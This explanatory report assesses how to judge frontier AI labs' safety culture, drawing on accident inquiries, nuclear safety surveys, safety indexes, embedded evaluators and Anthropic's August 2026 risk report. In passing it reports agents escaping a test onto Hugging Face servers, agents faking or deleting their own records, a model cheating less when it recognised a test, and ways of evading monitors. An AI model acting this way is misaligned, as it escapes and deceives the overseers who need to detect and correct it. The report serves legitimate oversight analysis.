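Lab B: 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.019

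Lab B is only twice as good as Lab A at avoiding flaws, but its run is nearly seven times safer because its advantages multiply. The next table shows how much Lab A would gain by copying each of Lab B's habits separately.

| What Lab A copies from Lab B | Calculation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) | 0.130 |
| Better inspection | 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) | 0.110 |
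| Acting on warnings | 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) | 0.074 |
| More careful training | 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) | 0.065 |

Better inspection alone achieves little at Lab A, because the lab ignores half of what it finds. A lab that responds to an accident by adding monitoring may be fixing the less important problem. OpenAI's monitors would have helped in July, but in June an alert did reach the staff.

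If no known method can detect the flaw, "missed" is 1 and "caught" is 0, so the chance of harm is 0.2 at Lab A and 0.1 at Lab B. Lab A's risk is then only twice Lab B's, and Lab B's risk is five times what it was before. If known methods could detect half of all flaws in principle, the chance of harm would be about 0.165 at Lab A and 0.06 at Lab B.

Larger runs may push every lab in this direction. Suppose Lab B plans a bigger model that is twice as likely to have a dangerous flaw, and that its inspectors would miss half of such flaws:

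0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.11

This is close to the risk the hurried lab takes today. Lab B's good record with present models is therefore a reason to trust it more than Lab A with the next run, but it isn't enough to show that the next run is safe.

In this simplified model, every missed or ignored flaw causes harm, and acting on a warning always prevents the harm. The model also treats the three habits as independent, but a single deadline can cause a coding error, shorten the inspection and make managers impatient with whoever reports a problem. Real labs are therefore likely to be good or bad at several of them at once, as in the example.

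### Columbia and Texas City

AI is too new for us to know how often poor habits lead to disaster, but older industries have investigated some of their accidents in detail. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. The shuttle broke apart on its return two weeks later and all seven astronauts died. Later that year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

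Foam had come off during most of the earlier launches for which pictures existed, although the design rules did not allow it. Because the shuttles kept coming home, managers had come to see foam as a maintenance problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked three times for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Board noted that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally somebody should have had to prove it was safe. The burden of proof was similar in the decision to let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June.

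The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that eight serious releases had come from the same stack in earlier years, and that BP had not properly investigated them. The board blamed cost-cutting and pressure to produce, and traced both to senior executives.

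A separate panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its falling personal injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But personal injuries are mostly things like falls and cuts, and a plant can reduce them while its tanks and alarms deteriorate. An AI company could make the same mistake if it concluded that its agents were under control because its chatbot rarely gave offensive answers.

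These inquiries are good evidence of how warnings get lost, but weaker evidence of how much culture raises the chance of an accident. Investigators who know that a disaster happened can find ignored warnings in almost any organisation, and they seldom examine similar organisations where nothing went wrong. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 and the loss of *Columbia*, and all of them returned. An organisation can have bad habits for a long time without an accident, so a clean record is little evidence that its habits are good.

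### Can a careful organisation avoid disasters?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, even with good management, in systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add complexity. He thought society should abandon some technologies altogether.

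Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. Their leaders gave safety priority, several people checked the same thing, and staff could report their own mistakes without fear. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck could halt flight operations, and had a duty to do so if they saw danger.

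Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found alarming near misses in an organisation with strict discipline and overlapping checks, and concluded that Perrow's pessimism fitted the evidence better. Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow did not say what accident rate would prove him wrong, and the Berkeley group chose to study organisations that had not yet had a disaster. The theories are also partly compatible, because good habits could make accidents rarer while the design of the system limits how rare they can become.

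The Hugging Face incident partly supports both views. OpenAI used Artifactory partly as a protection, so that agents could install software without contacting public sites directly, but it became their main route to the internet. This is the kind of interaction that Perrow warned about. However, the system was not tightly coupled in May and June, when staff had weeks to stop the tests. An organisation with an aircraft carrier's habits would probably have stopped them in that time.

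People may now have less time to step in when something goes wrong. The agents found exposed Hugging Face passwords on 10 July and were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers the next day. OpenAI is working towards systems that shut down severe incidents without waiting for a person. Such systems may be necessary when incidents move this fast, but they also add another complicated component that could fail unexpectedly.

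### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, so it is harder for them to recognise a warning than for refinery workers, who know that petrol vapour burns, or an aircraft carrier's crew, who know what a failed landing looks like. High-reliability organisations also improve through practice. A carrier's crew lands planes thousands of times using equipment that changes slowly. A lab carries out few frontier runs, and each produces a system with new abilities, so habits that suited the last model may be wrong for the next.

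Unlike foam, an AI system can interfere with the investigation, and careful inspection is worth much less if the system can alter the evidence. OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found their answers, and they extensively researched how to fake or delete their own records. Wijk and colleagues found successful faking, all of it on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

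AI labs also differ from the organisations that the Berkeley group studied in the commercial pressure they face. A lab that delays a run may lose customers and staff to its rivals, whereas a navy loses no customers when it cancels a landing. This makes BP a closer comparison than an aircraft carrier.

A lab can usually stop a training run at a checkpoint, an advantage that a pilot in mid-air doesn't have. Stopping is expensive but physically easy, so willingness to stop matters more for a lab than for companies in many other dangerous industries.

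### Careful work on an unsolved problem

Mowshowitz uses the name "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" for Amodei's position that running everything very well, with moderate caution, can reduce AI's risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz agrees that bad work can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts the rest of the theory without arguing for it. He thinks Amodei has to assert it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

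The full objection is that careful work can't replace a method nobody has. If researchers don't know how to give a very capable model the aims they intend, a careful team will apply an inadequate method without mistakes and still get a dangerous model. In the example, this happens when known methods can't detect the flaw, which leaves Lab B with a risk of 0.1 despite its better habits.

Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which matters to anyone who relies on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not yet exist.

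Safety culture includes the willingness to wait. A careful lab that knows it lacks a method for making a model safe can choose not to train it, which avoids the risk of that run. Amodei argues that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

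This reply answers the objection only for a lab that recognises what it doesn't know and uses the time well. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. The delay to its next pretraining run counts in its favour, but Cheng noted this autumn that its public roadmap of safety priorities contained no goal for alignment. The evidence from 2026 may also make careful work look more effective than it is, because it includes only the failures that somebody detected, and nobody knows how many others there were.

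A lab's habits could plausibly change the risk severalfold when a run is a modest step beyond present models and its likely faults resemble known ones. Skilful execution deserves much less credit when a run is large enough to produce faults that current tests can't find. In that case, the judge should give more weight to whether the lab has ever given up something valuable because it did not understand what it was building.

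## Whether safety culture can be measured

Most evidence that a lab has careful habits is indirect. It comes from staff questionnaires, company documents, incident records, the treatment of people who complain, reports from outsiders who work on site, and what the lab has given up for safety. Older industries have relied mainly on questionnaires and have some data on how well these predict trouble.

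### Asking the staff

A safety culture survey asks employees how far they agree with statements about their workplace, such as "I am not afraid to report my own mistakes to a supervisor." Researchers often call the result safety climate, meaning the staff's shared perception of how much their organisation values safety. A survey can reach people who would never approach an inspector, and it can show that staff are afraid. The US nuclear regulator had repeatedly stepped in to repair the culture at power plants, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) describes surveys in which too many of the regulator's own employees said they feared reprisals.

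Surveys are poor at finding bad habits that everyone shares. NASA's managers had grown used to foam falling off the shuttle's fuel tank, and a questionnaire in 2002 might well have recorded their confidence as a good sign.

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, published between 2006 and 2010. In all three, a better safety climate correlated with fewer accidents or injuries.

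| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Size of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke (2006), looking back at past accidents | 25 | 0.22 |
| Clarke (2006), following staff after the survey | 6 | 0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues (2009) | 6 | 0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues (2010) | 11 | 0.24 |

An accident can sour people's opinion of their employer, so a low score on a survey taken afterwards may be a result of the accident. Clarke found a stronger relationship in the studies that measured climate first, which is reassuring, but only six studies did so. Individual studies that followed workplaces over time have had conflicting results. Neal and Griffin tracked groups of workers for five years and found that climate did not predict the next year's accident rate, although the workers' safety behaviour did.

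Most of this research measures personal injuries, but BP's Texas City explosion showed that injury rates can be a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. Someone judging an AI lab needs to know whether safety culture predicts how well an organisation controls a dangerous system.

### Sixty-three nuclear sites

Morrow and colleagues tested this on American nuclear power. Two of the three researchers worked for the regulator and the third for the industry's safety institute. They invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers to take an online survey between June and August 2010, and used 2,876 responses from 63 sites, which made up 97% of the sites operating in the country. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table gives six of these.

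| Measure of performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
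| Staff injury rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

The survey began partway through 2010, so only the 2011 outcomes clearly follow it. The overall score correlated significantly with six of the 11 measures for 2010 and seven for 2011. By chance alone, about one of these 22 correlations would be significant, so there is very probably a real relationship, even allowing for some overlap between the measures.

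The relationship is modest, though. If scores and outcomes both followed a bell curve, a correlation of size r would let someone pick the better of two random sites with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For emergency shutdowns in 2011, where r is 0.27, this gives 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The strongest correlation for that year, 0.45, gives 65%. With only 63 sites, the true correlation for shutdowns could be from about 0.02 to 0.49. The study also doesn't show that culture caused the difference, since a well-funded plant may have both happier staff and better pumps.

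Some questions were much more useful than others. Sites whose staff reported less of a questioning attitude, which includes promptly reporting unsafe conditions, had more complaints to the regulator in both years (correlations of −0.41 and −0.48). The questions about personal responsibility were nearly useless. Answers averaged 6.54 out of 7, because almost everyone believes that they take safety seriously. A survey of an AI lab should therefore ask what colleagues and managers do. Even promising results can be unstable, as the correlation between training quality and shutdowns was −0.46 in 2010 but only −0.09 a year later.

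There are too few frontier AI labs to repeat this study on them. With five labs, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Researchers could instead compare teams within one lab. Zohar (2000) did this at one manufacturing company and found that a group's safety climate predicted its minor injuries over five months. An AI lab could check whether teams with low safety climate scores later make more errors when setting up training runs.

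### Grading companies from outside

Outsiders who can't survey a company's staff can still grade what it publishes. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence, which runs to 3 June, is mostly public documents and news reports. The Institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, and five answered. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance graded the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

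| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

Only one of the 37 indicators is wholly about culture. It concerns whether employees feel able to report safety problems, judging by leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents. A second indicator, on risk governance, includes culture among several other topics. If the experts weighted the indicators within a domain equally, the first would account for

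1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24

or about 4% of the overall grade. Information sharing accounts for a sixth of it, and disclosure counts in other domains too, such as in how openly a company describes its testing methods. One indicator records whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy more than care in the laboratory.

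Ranking the companies by information sharing gives the same order as ranking them overall, apart from ties. Careful companies may be more open, but the index can't separate care from openness. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, that it can't independently verify what companies claim, and that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture.

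OpenAI led the index's risk assessment domain because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with external testers. But its agents had already reached the internet from inside one of those tests before the Institute stopped collecting evidence. No outsider could have known this in June, and one case can't discredit the index. Still, the grade depended on which tests OpenAI ran, not on how its staff handled the warnings.

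The index is more useful where the experts could compare a company's policy with its conduct. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Very low grades are also informative, because a company with no published safety framework and no known channel for reporting problems gives anyone judging it nothing to rely on.

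### Counting incidents and near misses

Incident records have the advantage of describing events instead of opinions. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that the regulator tracks lesser events, such as unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. AI companies have no agreed unit like this, so one company may record an event as an incident while another treats it as a routine bug.

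Raw counts can also make a lab look safer than it is when it records few of its near misses. Suppose Lab A has 100 near misses in a year and records 20% of them, while Lab B has 40 and records 80%. Lab A's log contains 20 near misses and Lab B's contains 32, so the safer lab looks worse. Where staff send reports also matters. A full internal log can be a sign of trust, but Morrow and colleagues suggest that many complaints to a regulator may mean staff have lost confidence in their company's own procedures.

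A judge learns more from who found an incident, how long it took to find and whether the same fault came back. OpenAI did badly on the first of these in July, when Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it searched its own transcripts but found one incident seven months late. Delays are harder to disguise than counts, because an outsider can often establish when an incident happened and when it was found. But no record covers the incidents that nobody noticed, and a careless lab probably has more of those.

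### What happens to people who speak up

Employees usually learn about a problem before anyone else, so how a company treats them is evidence about what it doesn't publish. A written whistleblowing policy shows who may receive a report and what protection the company promises, but not whether employees dare to use it.

Departures provide some evidence about a lab's safety culture. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Jan Leike, who left that year, said that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products". People who leave know the company well, but they are not a random sample of its staff, and Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor.

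OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to interpret. On 9 October, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no further details.

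Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, give a different account of each case:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The letter says he followed OpenAI's policies as they stood, at a time when the company was still writing the rules for such investigations. He said separately that OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR.
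- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. By this account, board members and senior executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

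All three deny leaking a story about less monitorable model designs to the press. They fear that their former colleagues can no longer tell which contacts with outsiders are allowed.

An outsider can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not named the policies or information involved and the researchers naturally present their own conduct favourably. Their letter confirms that one of them opened a message she was not meant to see. A company with an excellent safety culture might also fire people for mishandling secrets, so the dismissals alone are fairly weak evidence of a bad one. Korbak's case is the most worrying, because his job was to talk to the people investigating the company's worst known incident.

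Even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues if nobody explains what was and wasn't allowed. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and a judge can check whether it does. A confidential survey of the remaining safety staff, run by an outsider, would test directly whether they have become more afraid to speak.

### Evaluators inside the company

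An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, so it learned mostly what it knew to ask about or what Anthropic chose to offer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself.

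Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026. Their duties include checking that the company follows its own safety practices, reporting incidents and examining how it trains models. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators similar access, but the two companies have since acted rather differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. The details come partly from Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators.

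OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
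| Access to models and records | Much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI | Not part of the published terms |
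| Publication | METR's own assessments, with no veto by Anthropic | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators may tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

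Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot but uses computing power, devices and desks that OpenAI provides. Anthropic states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR has substantial funds of its own. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Critics think OpenAI's pilot falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships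 with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

The lack of Slack access matters a lot for measuring culture, because people reveal more about their priorities when they argue over a deadline than when they answer an interviewer. Apollo's agreement also lets it publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and a pattern of refusals would be informative. OpenAI's pilot is mostly an inspection of models and monitoring, and Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to observing how people work.

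METR is not an ideal observer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to the company. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for a financial audit.

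METR's published work is some evidence of its independence. It has publicly faulted Anthropic's staff survey and disclosed how much the company redacted, which an organisation under Anthropic's control would probably not have done. METR's lack of authority is a less serious flaw than it would be in a regulator, because an observer only has to see clearly and publish honestly. Anthropic's power to end METR's access would be a problem in either role, since it gives METR a reason to soften its criticism. A bank can't remove the supervisors stationed inside it, so Amodei's comparison of the scheme to bank supervision fails on this point.

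### Four objections

The nuclear survey suggests that safety culture can be measured to some extent, although some critics consider it too vague to measure. Workers at the same site tended to agree with one another, and average scores differed between sites by more than chance would explain. But the survey largely recorded whether staff believed that their managers were serious about safety, which is only part of safety culture. Its largest group of questions, on management's commitment to safety, had a correlation of 0.98 with the total score, partly because those questions made up a third of the survey. Morrow and colleagues also warn that no established threshold separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, so scores can be used to rank organisations but not to certify them.

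A lab can also stage good behaviour while someone is watching. The nuclear researchers had senior managers announce their survey and encourage people to take part, and about half of those invited did not reply. It helps if evaluators select respondents at random and ask about particular events that they can check against the logs. An evaluator who stays for months is harder to deceive than one who visits for a day. None of these methods works well when a company's staff sincerely share a false confidence.

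The hardest objection to answer is that there are too few serious accidents to test whether safety culture scores predict them. The nuclear study links survey scores to shutdowns and impurities, but no reactor in it melted down. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) names the lack of a strong safety culture as an important cause of that disaster, but investigators reached this diagnosis after the event. Small failures may predict large ones if both have the same causes. It is less certain that they do in AI than in nuclear power, because a larger model may fail in ways that no earlier model has.

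Finally, when a score decides something important, people try to game it. If a regulator approved training runs based on staff surveys, managers would coach their staff, and employees who own shares in the lab would know which answers protected the shares' value. A regulator can limit this by changing the questions, combining several measures, and using surveys to find problems rather than to approve runs. For approval, it needs evidence that a careless lab would find too hard to fake.

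### Choices that cost something

The value of such evidence depends on how much more often strong labs produce it than weak ones. Suppose that a judge starts with a 50% belief that a lab's culture is strong. The lab then publishes a whistleblowing policy, which 80% of strong labs and 60% of weak ones do. The judge's belief should rise to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

Now suppose instead that the lab gives up several months of progress to fix a fault, which 50% of strong labs and 10% of weak ones would do:

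(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 83%

The same arithmetic applies when a sign is missing. The belief falls to 33% without the policy and to 36% without the sacrifice. Signs that are easy to produce, like the policy, are therefore informative mainly when a lab lacks them, which is another reason to take the index's lowest grades more seriously than the differences near the top. It would take six independent signs of this kind to match the sacrifice, and they are rarely independent, since one policy team can write all six documents.

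Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run and moved technical staff to safety work, and OpenAI decided to keep its largest reinforcement learning run on hold over the summer. These are costly signs of this kind, but their strength as evidence depends on the guess that 10% of weak labs would act the same way. Both companies acted after alarming incidents and under public scrutiny, which might have led a weak lab to do the same. If 30% of weak labs would have done so, the belief rises only to about 63%.

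A lab might also delay a run because its chips are late or its data aren't ready, and describe this as caution. Once delays earn approval, it could announce an early date that it never meant to keep. An embedded evaluator who can read the original schedule and the discussion of it could detect both. A sacrifice that nobody demanded is better evidence than one made in response to a scandal, but it is mainly evidence of the priorities of the executives who made it. Engineers on call at night may have quite different habits.

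In the earlier example, the risk of serious harm from a run was 13% at the hurried lab and 1.9% at the careful one. A judge who can't tell which kind of lab is asking, and gives each a 50% chance, should expect a risk of about 7.5%. The sign of strength that is easy to produce lowers this to 6.7%, and the one that is hard to produce lowers it to 3.8%. Even then, the lab has a one-in-six chance of being the hurried kind, which accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. A judge who has found one hard-to-produce sign of strength should therefore keep looking for signs of weakness.

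## Reading the written argument that a run is safe

A judge who can't measure a lab's culture precisely can still ask the lab to write down why it believes continuing is safe. This explanation is usually written as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades.

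A safety case argues for a main claim, for instance that a lab's staff can safely use a new model to write code. It breaks this into claims that would together make it true, such as that the model can't switch off its monitoring and that staff would notice an attempt in time. Each of these needs evidence, perhaps a test in which the model failed to switch off the monitoring. The evidence in turn depends on assumptions, such as that the model was really trying. If it failed on purpose, the test shows nothing, and the main claim loses its support however well the lab did everything else. The most important assumptions to check are those that several claims share.

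### Anthropic's argument about its present models

Anthropic built the misalignment part of its August 2026 Risk Report this way. The report was published on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The misalignment part contains eight numbered claims, mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally.

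The top claim is that these models pose a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic considers only cases where a model deliberately misuses its access to an organisation's systems, not honest mistakes or sloppy code. It lists eight forms this misuse could take. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could plant hidden flaws in code or training data to help later models. It could copy itself to outside computers or run unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also undermine other AI companies or governments.

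The argument then sorts misalignment by whether Anthropic already has reason to think it exists and by how widely it shows. Pervasive misalignment affects so many situations that training or testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions rare enough for testers to miss. For each kind,

risk = chance that it exists × harm it would do unchecked × share of that harm nobody prevents

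**Claim 1** is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's checks without leaving evidence. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at omitting things from their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with such abilities might also recognise the tests.

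**Claim 2** is that the faults Anthropic already knows about will do little harm. The company has seen its models misbehave, but judges that they were trying too hard to finish a task rather than pursuing aims of their own. It had not yet assessed the records of AISI's July test, in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, and in September it was still planning to do so.

**Claim 3** is that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it in four ways and states its confidence in each:

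- Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training these models received produced it.
- The alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of the models' behaviour, makes it "unlikely".

None of the four supports "very unlikely" by itself. Together they can, but only if they would fail for different reasons. The last one is now less convincing, because Anthropic admitted in its study of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Those incidents arose in unusual circumstances, so they don't refute claim 3, but they show that the audits can miss serious misalignment.

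**Claim 4** is that hidden misalignment confined to particular situations will also do little harm. Anthropic is less confident in this claim, which it supports mostly with its experience so far and the difficulty present models would have completing every step of a catastrophic plan. An unfinished experiment described in the same report suggests why confidence is hard to justify. Researchers trained an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. It cheated much less when they presented a task as a test for cheating, and often reasoned that the test called for restraint. Where it saw no sign of a grader, it looked fairly well behaved.

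**Claim 5** is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known faults and from context-dependent ones. Most of the argument is a chain of four steps: a harmful model would try more than once, some attempts would happen where monitors look, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would respond. If monitors catch 30% of attempts and a model makes five independent ones, the chance of catching at least one is

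1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

It is 30% with a single attempt, and a model that acts only where it isn't monitored may never trigger an alarm. Anthropic concedes that its monitoring has gaps a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict.

A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar gives another reason for doubt. Anthropic said at the time that the earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months, and that it began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The break-ins happened during security tests, whereas claim 5 mostly concerns everyday use inside the company. Even so, staff who missed real intrusions for months could also be slow to notice sabotage.

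**Claim 6** is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe even from hidden, pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would already have failed to notice it across a wide range of situations, so there would be little reason to expect the company to stop the resulting harm.

**Claim 7** is that the eight pathways cover the danger well enough. The evidence is that Anthropic's staff looked for others and found none that mattered as much. Mowshowitz replies that the dangers people have thought of are a poor sample of the ones they haven't. He adds that much of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was a side effect of agents trying to get a high score, which a list focused on deliberate sabotage can easily miss.

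**Claim 8** is that nobody is likely to have deliberately engineered dangerous misalignment. Anthropic argues that this would be hard to do without being noticed and that few people would want a catastrophe. But someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more damage than they intended.

### Claims that fail together

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. If a model can hide its behaviour, a clean assessment is poor evidence for claim 3, a clean history is poor evidence for claim 4, and the monitors in claims 5 and 6 may detect nothing. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if those models weren't hiding anything either.

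An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has strong covert abilities.

| | Without covert abilities (95%) | With covert abilities (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hidden misalignment | 1% | 20% | 1.95% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 90% | 14% |

Someone who treated the two claims as independent would multiply the averages:

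0.0195 × 0.14 ≈ 0.27%

The correct calculation keeps the two cases apart:

0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 1.0%

The risk is nearly four times as high, and about 90% of it comes from the unlikely case in which claim 1 is false, so a reader with limited time should examine the evidence for claim 1 first.

Claim 7 can undermine the argument in a different way, because the other claims mostly concern harm through the eight pathways. If there is a ninth pathway, the other claims could all be true and the conclusion could still be wrong.

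### The verdict and its stated limits

Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", partly because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. It thinks its arguments probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it is uncertain. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberate tampering as only "low" in claim 8, so the overall risk can't be lower than that. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

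In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from that summer's models very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic still called the risk very low for Claude Mythos Preview, "but higher than for previous models". These terms have no strict definitions, so nobody can tell whether a "low" risk is below a numerical limit such as 1%.

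Besides the possibility of sudden change with scale, the August report lists three limitations:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Models might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

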